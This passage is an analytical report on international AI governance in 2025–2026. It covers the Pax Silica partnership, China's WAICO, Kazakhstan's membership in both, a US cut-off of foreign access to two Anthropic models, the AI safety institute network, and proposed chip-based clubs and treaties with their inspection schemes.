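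Israel's war in Gaza shows how hard it is to verify how a state uses military AI, even one that endorsed the declaration. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing anonymous intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Foreign governments had no good way to determine which account was right without access to the system and its records.

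The texts also lack the mine treaty's simple rule. Any use of an antipersonnel mine breaks the treaty, whereas an army can use AI to choose targets and still claim that it tested the system and trained its staff. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which some veterans of the landmine campaign helped found, wants a treaty with firmer limits on weapons that select and attack people without human control. More than 120 governments support negotiating one, but several leading military powers, including the United States, Russia and India, have resisted. Supporters of these weapons can argue that better software would reduce civilian casualties, which nobody could plausibly claim about mines.

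The military value of AI is also high and rising. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that software that steers the drone over this last stretch raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs one or two drones per hit instead of about seven. An army that gave this up out of respect for a norm would lose far more than the United States did by leaving its mines in storage.

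Russia's neighbours gave six months' notice before leaving the landmine ban, and Finland will need years to rebuild its stock of mines. An army can abandon a promise about software without announcing it, and other governments may learn of it only in a war, if at all. Members of an agreement on military AI would therefore have reason to suspect one another as well as outsiders.

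## Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Only 35 governments endorsed the latest text on military AI, but governments have been more willing to organise around the supply of AI. In December 2025 the United States and six partners founded Pax Silica, a non-binding supply-chain partnership to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI depends on. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. WAICO's main stated purpose is to spread AI to countries that lack it. Neither group is an AI safety club, but they compete for some of the same members, and Kazakhstan has joined both.

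### What Pax Silica's members promised

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) commits them to very little. The signatories "encourage" joint work on everything from mineral refining to frontier models, "intend" to cooperate more on security, and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration has no deadlines, no budget and no procedure for expelling a member, and it does not contain the word "safety".

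The signatories' concerns are economic. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect investors from dumping, and help one another enforce their controls on sensitive technology. They do not name China, although its hold on rare earths makes it the obvious target. The State Department said at the launch that the partnership was "not about isolating others", according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. *Pax Silica*, by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, points out that the declaration introduced no new chip policies. It gave a new name to work already under way, such as mining agreements with Australia and Japan and efforts to coordinate export controls with Japan and the Netherlands.

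Pax Silica members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to Stanciuc's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026). It is unclear how much public money they can expect. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

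Membership can also provoke opposition at home. The Philippines, a member, is the planned site of a Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that tens of thousands of people there were protesting against it.

### From seven signatories to 24

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration in January 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that India signed in February at an AI summit in New Delhi. Finland, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden had also joined by June.

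Ten more signed at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June: the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues put the total at 24, counting the EU as one signatory. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

The members' political systems range from Gulf monarchies to Nordic democracies. Many members have something the supply chain needs. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, Argentina and Chile have lithium, and Panama has its canal. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports criticism that the group is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but Bean is still optimistic about its prospects.

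At the June summit, the United States and 34 other governments also signed a looser text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than primarily through restriction, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

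The statement's wording is softer than that. The signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment", and they hope to export AI technology together. A government could pass a demanding safety law and plausibly claim to have kept to the statement. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, saw no obstacle to joining Pax Silica itself and signed its declaration for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Still, the group is an unlikely place to negotiate safety rules, because its largest member campaigns against restriction.

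### Pax Pass and the San Francisco Declaration

The most concrete benefit offered to members is Pax Pass, a scheme to speed their shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals through Panama. A shipper would submit its cargo lists and customs declarations to a shared platform, which would verify the shipment cryptographically and use AI to estimate the risk that something was wrong with it. Panamanian customs officers could then let approved cargo through and concentrate inspections on the rest.

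The State Department invited bids for what appears to be the same platform, under the name Silicon Highway, and offered up to $50 million. The official listing put the programme's estimated total funding at $0, and the department has not explained the discrepancy. Applications closed on 20 August, and by 17 November Bureaucracy Times had found no record of an award. The department wants to extend the platform to other members if the Panama trial works.

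Pax Pass would be a weak form of conditional access because an outsider could still ship through Panama, only more slowly, and so would lose little by staying out. The conditions concern where the cargo came from and who is shipping it, not how safely the owner of the chips trains its models.

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), summarising the State Department's account, reports that the ten agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that need protection. A technology counts as sensitive if, for example, a hostile actor that stole or bought it would gain a significant military advantage or undue economic leverage. The governments also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial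 hubs and technology security.

The declaration goes further than the December 2025 one because governments that share a list of sensitive technologies can more easily restrict the same exports. But it does not specify how governments will carry out their commitments. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) interpreted it as a message to China, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

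*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signatories as the original seven plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The Netherlands, Germany and the EU did not sign. An inner group that wanted to tighten controls on chipmaking machines would therefore have to negotiate separately with the Dutch government.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

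China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Li also presented a thirteen-point plan for governing AI. Xi promoted the proposal that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement at the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026. WAICO will be headquartered in Shanghai.

The proposal would let any sovereign state join, whatever its political system. Its stated aims were to widen access to AI, train people in countries that lack expertise, and close what Chinese officials call the global intelligence gap. Its principles included safety, respect for sovereignty, and open cooperation.

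Members' obligations to one another are much less clear. A month before the signing, nobody had settled who would pay for the organisation or how it would make decisions. In August 2026, after the signing, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) still raised the questions of what Kazakhstan had agreed to do and how WAICO would implement it.

China's most useful offer to members may be its models. Xi has promoted Chinese open-weight models as an alternative for countries that cannot afford or easily obtain the leading proprietary ones. But a country can download an open-weight model without joining WAICO, so access to these models is a weak reason to join. Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models, according to *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026).

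### Comparing fifteen AI governance bodies

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the Chinese proposal with fourteen other international bodies and texts on AI. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They finished their draft in June 2026, so they coded the proposal, not the agreement governments signed in July.

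For each case the researchers read a public document and recorded who could join. They placed membership on a scale from 0, for a closed club, to 1, for a body open to every state. They gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored how strongly each text emphasised various principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores in an index:

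*orientation* = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act scores −2, with full marks for rights and safety and none for sovereignty, development or openness. A text with full marks for those last three and half marks for rights and safety would score +2. The table gives eight of the fifteen results.

| Body or text | Who can join | Breadth (0 to 1) | Orientation | Machinery (0 to 5) |
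|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Any state | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club members | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
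| International network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | EU countries | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap. Only the WAICO proposal and China's 2023 initiative combined open membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. The bodies that admit only states with shared values all leaned towards rights and safety.

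The place is less empty than they suggest. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state and scores only half a point below China's 2023 initiative, so the result depends on the choice of cutoff. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and seem to favour sovereignty and development. Nobody has yet checked whether a second team of coders would give the same scores.

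The researchers also found, without relying on the index, that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central aim, while six of the other seven did. WAICO may therefore attract governments that have no objection to Western safety rules but want help that the Western bodies rarely offer. The researchers think WAICO will probably act less as a rival rule-maker than as a place where developing countries agree on a common position before taking it to the United Nations.

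The researchers did not code Pax Silica, which would fit their scheme badly. It is a club led by the United States, but it admits monarchies and has no rules on rights or safety.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Within weeks Kazakhstan also became a founding member of WAICO, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev has offered to host its first meeting. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both. It has long followed what its diplomats call a multi-vector policy, which means keeping practical ties with competing powers without aligning with any one of them.

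On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement that joining a competing initiative could jeopardise a country's place in Pax Silica. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described signing the declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It did not name China, but Stanciuc writes that Kazakhstan's double membership prompted the letter.

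The declaration does not forbid members from joining other groups, so the State Department was proposing to add a condition after countries had signed. It also proposed to press this condition even on governments that had signed only the opportunity statement.

There is no public evidence that Washington sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when it would go out or whether the wording would change, and the department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". A week later the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. Even so, every signatory could see from the leak what American officials were considering.

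Astana has not given an official public answer either. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist quoted by Haidar, thought Kazakhstan was unlikely to stop cooperating with China on AI, and that much would depend on how far Washington was prepared to go. On 13 September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described the country as a member of both groups. Five days later, an American consul general told Kemelova (2026) that relations with Kazakhstan had never been stronger (*'Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,' US Consul General Says*). Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did thirteen other members, so its absence is not evidence of punishment.

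Kazakhstan has good reasons to wait. China is its neighbour and one of its largest trading partners, and leaving WAICO would risk offending it. Most of what the United States could withhold is investment that has not yet arrived.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States. Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American reactor operators received, according to The Times of Central Asia. A Kazakh mining group also plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, one of the metals that China has restricted. Expelling Kazakhstan would push away the kind of supplier that Washington founded Pax Silica to win. Penalties in Nordhaus's carbon club can also fail because they hurt the countries that impose them.

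A less useful country might be easier to frighten. Only one country is known to be among both the 24 Pax Silica signatories and the 29 that signed in Shanghai. Some governments may have stayed out of China's organization to avoid annoying the United States, even before anyone drafted a letter, but many others might have had no interest in joining anyway.

### Did Pax Silica provoke the Chinese organisation?

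The order of events rules out the simplest version of this idea.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Mostly advanced economies found the Global Partnership on AI, for states with shared democratic values |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative |
| July 2025 | China proposes WAICO |
| December 2025 | Seven countries sign the Pax Silica Declaration |
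| June 2026 | Pax Silica reaches 24 signatories |
| July 2026 | 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement |
| August 2026 | Reuters reports the draft American letter |

China proposed WAICO more than four months before Pax Silica existed, so Pax Silica cannot have caused the proposal. It could have sped up the signing or led particular countries to take part, but no public evidence shows that it did.

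Earlier exclusion may better explain WAICO. The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane argue that dissatisfied states can respond to exclusion by building a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones, rather than working only from within. They call this "competitive regime creation", and Guey and colleagues think WAICO fits the description. Members of the Global Partnership on AI had defined it by democratic values that China's government does not share, and the United States had cut off China's supply of advanced chips. In its 2023 initiative, China had already objected to exclusive groups and to barriers in the AI supply chain.

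However, China was never completely excluded. It signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and it takes part in the UN's work on AI. It had also wanted for years to write the rules for AI instead of accepting other countries' rules, and it could have founded an organisation for that reason even if it had never been excluded. Exclusion probably explains WAICO's design better than its existence. China had failed other groups' tests of values, so it had an obvious reason to found a body without such a test and to expect other governments in the same position to join.

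In the best-documented reaction between the two groups, the United States made Pax Silica more exclusive in response to China's organization. American officials drafted their letter after Kazakhstan had signed in Shanghai. Before that, Pax Silica had no stated rule about membership in other groups. The change may drive some countries towards China's organization.

Beijing's response to the San Francisco Declaration was rhetorical. The Foreign Ministry repeated that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs in the field, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). The state-owned newspaper argued that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs for everyone and deprive foreign companies of a large market. It also claimed that American export controls had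 helped China's chipmakers. The next day, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) accused the ten signatories of building "an exclusive small circle".

China made much the same objections in its 2023 initiative, so they are poor evidence that the declaration changed Chinese policy. They are also selective, since China restricts exports of rare earths. But the newspaper cited a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that describes a real difficulty for Washington. The report found that many middle powers were "joining everything" on AI regulation instead of choosing sides, a habit the draft letter condemned.

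### When allies lost access to American models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made the American developer Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as The National reported. The order made no exception for allies, so it shut out a British engineer in California as well as a company in Shanghai. According to Anthropic, the department was worried that someone might compromise the models and misuse them.

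The cut-off began on 12 June and ended on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It was therefore in force during the Pax Silica summit, where American officials invited other governments to build on American AI. When The National asked about the order, a State Department representative replied that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". Helberg told the summit that a careful approach to releasing the most advanced models protected friends and partners from attack.

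That argument is serious because a model that is very good at finding software flaws could do great harm before its developer had secured it, and a government that fears this may not have time to sort friendly users from hostile ones. But the founding members had declared that they would try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. For nineteen days, Japan and Britain had no more access to these two models than countries that had not signed.

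The direct loss was small, about 5 percent of a year's use, but the order did more harm to confidence. A hospital or bank that builds its software around a foreign model must now plan for losing access to it without notice, so it may pay for a second supplier or choose a weaker model it can run itself. In the earlier model of when a state joins, the promised benefit *S* is worth less to a government that doubts it will last. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution wrote on the day access returned that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

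Governments still treated membership as worth having, however. Ten joined Pax Silica while the cut-off was in force, and ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. Some had probably decided to join before the order came, and others may have cared more about investment and chips than about access to two models.

The WAICO signing came about two weeks after the cut-off ended. The cut-off gave China a selling point, because nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded. But the limits Beijing was considering on its best models could expose foreign users to the same risk with future releases.

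Membership in Pax Silica did not protect access to chips either. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November and the next day became one of the five countries covered by the new American licensing rule for advanced chips. A Pax Silica member can therefore lose access to American technology without breaking any rules, whereas the ozone treaty let even an outsider such as Colombia keep its trade by following the rules.

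## AI safety agreements among allies, existing and proposed

Pax Silica has no safety rules, and it is still unclear what WAICO will require of its members. Allied governments cooperate on AI safety in other groups, but none of those groups can penalise outsiders. Researchers have designed several agreements that could penalise them, mostly by withholding chips.

### The network of safety institutes

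An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to work together on safety research, testing methods and the interpretation of test results, and to share information with countries at every stage of development.

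Before the meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on its general knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to make up answers. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Two governments could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it was safe, which would be a problem for any club that wanted to certify models or countries.

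Britain and America soon dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how Britain's became the AI Security Institute and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre also gained the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

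In February 2026 the network published a list of testing practices its members agreed on. The announcement by NIST, the American standards agency, gives countering authoritarian influence as one aim of US participation (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). In July the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. Its next guidance will cover AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

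The ten members are the same as in 2024. Germany, which takes part only through the EU, decided in June 2026 to create its own institute. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points out that the government has not yet decided what happens when its researchers find a serious risk.

The network has no leverage over outsiders. Its guidance does not bind even its members, and China, which is not a member, loses nothing by ignoring it. Outsiders may still copy the guidance, and a company that sells in several countries would probably prefer one set of tests to ten. This kind of diffusion works best among governments and companies that already want models tested.

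### The Hiroshima code and the Council of Europe convention

In 2023 the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code advises them to test whether a model could help make biological weapons or copy itself, and to invest in cybersecurity. Kraus quotes a former White House adviser as saying that the G7 based the code largely on promises leading companies had already made to the Biden administration.

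In 2024 Japan recruited 49 countries and regions to a group that supports the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Since April 2025 the OECD has published companies' own reports on how they follow the process's code of conduct, but it does not audit them. The only penalty for ignoring the code is that a company may look bad beside its competitors. The G7's interest has also faded. Its leaders' 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety".

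The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention is a treaty, so it can bind the states that ratify it. It requires them to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. The United States was among the first signatories, but Kraus notes that it had sought exemptions for private companies. Under the final text, each party can either apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or deal with the risks in some other way. The treaty does not cover national defence.

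Countries outside Europe can join the convention, but those that stay out face no trade restrictions. The convention therefore has little influence over a foreign developer unless a member's domestic law applies to that developer.

### Five designs for a club with leverage

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as the FATF judges their controls on money laundering. Certified countries would restrict AI trade with uncertified ones. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests a club led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would have to share the benefits of AI with poorer members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows from the nuclear supply rules to propose a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members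 would sell the most advanced chips only to countries that complied with safeguards.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's plan, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers possible wording. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, share this goal but would start with middle powers, meaning countries with some economic weight that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI.

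| Proposal | What members must do | What joiners receive | What outsiders lose | Who is needed to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | License frontier developers and large data centres; pass audits | Access to members' AI markets; help with monitoring; possibly chips | Sales of AI products to members; chips and models | A group of like-minded states, number left open |
| O'Keefe | Regulate frontier AI; share its benefits; control exports | Cheaper models, computing power, training or cash | Chips, large-scale cloud computing, high-risk models | The United States and its allies in the chip supply chain |
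| Belfield | Regulate frontier training; track chips; accept monitoring | Permission to import advanced chips in bulk | Advanced chips | Five chip suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea |
| MIRI's treaty | Ban large training runs and some research; open chip sites to inspectors | Use of supervised chips; technical help | Chips, chipmaking machines and sales of AI services; as a last resort, the AI facilities themselves | The United States and China |
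| Middle-power agreement | Accept limits on dangerous AI research; impose penalties together | Trade with members; a shared defence against retaliation | AI hardware, software and services, then other trade | Countries with 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population |

### Losing access and regaining it

The plan from Trager and colleagues explains most fully how an outsider would come under pressure. Suppose a country has a growing AI industry but no law on frontier models. The process would run roughly as follows:

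1. The organisation sets minimum standards. A certified country must license any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Auditors examine the country's laws and its ability to enforce them. They find no licensing system and refuse to certify it.
3. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include the country's AI. Its AI companies lose those markets, as do manufacturers that build its models into their goods.
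4. Certified countries stop exporting specialised chips and advanced models to it.
5. Its companies try to rent computing power abroad, but data centres in certified countries may not serve unlicensed developers.
6. The country passes a licensing law and sets up a regulator. If it lacks experts, it can ask the organisation to monitor its companies. It then applies for another audit.
7. Once it has its certificate, importers in member countries can buy its AI products again, and exporters may apply to sell it chips.

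Aviation regulators already do something similar. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the UN agency's standards.

Members are tempted to keep trading with the outsider and leave others to punish it. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a member that doesn't enforce them risks losing its own certificate. They admit that governments would find this version harder to agree on. If a large market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could collapse.

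The import ban would probably be the weakest step. Like the ozone treaty's abandoned ban on goods made with CFCs, it would depend on detecting something that may not be evident in the finished product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and mention techniques for marking digital files so that buyers can trace their origin. Until these techniques work reliably, most of the pressure would come from restrictions on chips and cloud computing.

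An outsider also can't be sure that complying would restore its access to chips. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues say certification would probably be necessary for chip exports but not sufficient, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons. Belfield likewise says only that members "can reassess" once a country complies. If chips are worth $3 billion a year to the outsider and complying costs $1 billion, then, leaving aside its other trade, it gains by complying only if its chance of getting the chips is better than one in three. China might reasonably put the chance lower. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, a finding that a country complied was enough to lift the trade bans.

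### Would the United States qualify?

All three plans led by allies rely on American chip designs and export controls, so the United States would have to accept the rules it imposed on others. Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the leading AI states would soon license developers or do something similar. The United States would fail an audit under their plan's standards, because its federal framework is still voluntary and California's law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but not to get a licence.

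Certified countries would then have to keep out American AI products, and few allies could do without them. They could instead lower the standards enough for the United States to qualify, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group changed its rule for India, but other applicants would ask for the same treatment.

Belfield replies that self-interest will lead the chip suppliers to cooperate. A government that regulates its own developers won't want competitors to escape the rules in a "compute haven" abroad, just as governments dislike tax havens. That gives the United States a reason to lead a club once it has regulated its own companies, but little reason to regulate them in the first place. Belfield also expects governments to act out of fear of unsafe AI, and the incidents of 2026 may have strengthened that fear.

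O'Keefe suggests that allies could ask for formal procedures to check powerful members that act alone. Allies have some bargaining power because controls on chipmaking machines need Dutch and Japanese cooperation. But O'Keefe concedes that governments may regulate their own leading companies leniently, and AI they develop themselves even more leniently. Trager and colleagues leave military and intelligence AI out of their plan because they expect arms control to take longer. This exclusion makes the plan easier to accept but lets state laboratories train whatever they like.

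Importing countries might object too. Belfield expects some to see the agreement as unfairly dividing states that are allowed to have advanced AI from those that aren't, and says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. The agreement would cover very few goods, since the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. O'Keefe proposes compensating members for the burden and letting the recipients take the lead in deciding what benefits they get. Some might prefer cash, and others might prefer help adapting models to local needs.

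Belfield's defence of the plan's leverage has held up less well. In 2024 he judged chip smuggling to be relatively small and Chinese self-sufficiency to be years, if not decades, away. Estimates of smuggling have since grown, and domestic chips now make up more than half of chip sales in China, though China still depends on foreign chips to train its best models. Belfield's argument that chips are hard to stockpile is still good. A buyer needs each new generation to keep up, so suppliers can renew the pressure every year or two.

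Belfield thinks the first members would probably be American allies, without China. Under the agreement, though, China could get the controls loosened by proving that it complied, an option the 2022 chip controls did not offer.

### A treaty that begins with Washington and Beijing

In the MIRI plan, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want the United States and China to found and lead a coalition that brings in everyone else.

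The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model carries systemic risk. The training run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have exceeded the limit. Members would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and let inspectors monitor them. Members could conduct smaller runs freely.

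*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require members to move any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to a declared site within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The draft lists the speed of one H100 as 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape inspection could hardly break the ban by itself. Someone could link many small clusters, however, and the draft also restricts research into training methods that would make this easier.

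The research limits go much further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit four years from now could produce a model that would take 81 times as much computing to train today. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a limit on computing alone would soon fail.

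Members would by default refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines to make them. MIRI's proposal would also ban members from importing outsiders' AI services. MIRI argues that an outsider's existing chips would wear out and become obsolete, and that no country could replace them if China, the United States and their allies all took part. Members would forbid their own citizens to help with banned research anywhere, so outsiders would struggle to recruit experts.

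If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow members to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Members would promise not to treat such action as aggression. That promise would not bind the outsider, which never agreed to the treaty and could regard the attack as an unlawful use of force. The draft invokes the right of self-defence, but attacking a data centre before any harm occurred would require a very broad reading of that right.

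A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters in that time. The landmine treaty lets members leave after six months and then rebuild their stocks, as Finland now plans to do.

Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China control of the treaty's governing council at first. The draft treaty instead creates a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, none of whom has a veto. Other countries would presumably prefer that version, but it would let a majority outvote both superpowers on matters such as inspections.

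The main difficulty, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge, is that neither superpower wants the treaty. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be reason enough. They also propose starting with confidence-building and openness, then adding restrictions as political support grows. The United States and China have at least started talking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, describe AI as a topic of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. Such a dialogue fits the opening stage of MIRI's plan but is still far from a ban on large training runs.

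### Inspection without trust

A country that joins any of these clubs must show that it follows the rules, often to governments that expect it to cheat, and it will want the same proof from them. O'Keefe says nobody knows whether inspectors can check AI at a cost that members would accept.

Trager and colleagues worry that inspectors might steal commercial secrets, and mention a belief that some states learned nuclear secrets through the IAEA. In their plan, national regulators would deal with companies, and the international organisation would mostly check the regulators. This protects secrets, but a Chinese official would then have to trust an American regulator to be strict with American companies, and vice versa.

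Belfield would start with checks that reveal little about what chips are being used for. An auditor could send randomly chosen chips a mathematical puzzle that they can answer promptly only if they are idle. A late answer might point to a secret training run, but the auditor would learn nothing about the chips' other work. Belfield treats visits to data centres as a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree its model for inspections.

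Scher and colleagues think such remote checks would not satisfy rivals. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips, and a puzzle is useless if the auditor doesn't know that a chip exists. They would therefore look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spying, and give inspectors continuing physical access to the sites. Under the draft treaty, a majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Both that country and the one requesting the inspection would have to approve the inspectors, so the treaty's agency would keep lists of acceptable people to prevent stalling.

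Even with good inspections, an applicant would have to reveal its data centres before it received any chips, and if the club then turned it down, its rivals would keep the information. O'Keefe raises the opposite worry for members, that a country might collect chips or model weights as its share of the benefits and then leave. The club could instead provide computing power from members' data centres and cut off a country that cheats. But after the United States suddenly withdrew two Anthropic models from all foreigners in June 2026, applicants may doubt that good behaviour alone would keep their access.

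### Middle powers against the superpowers

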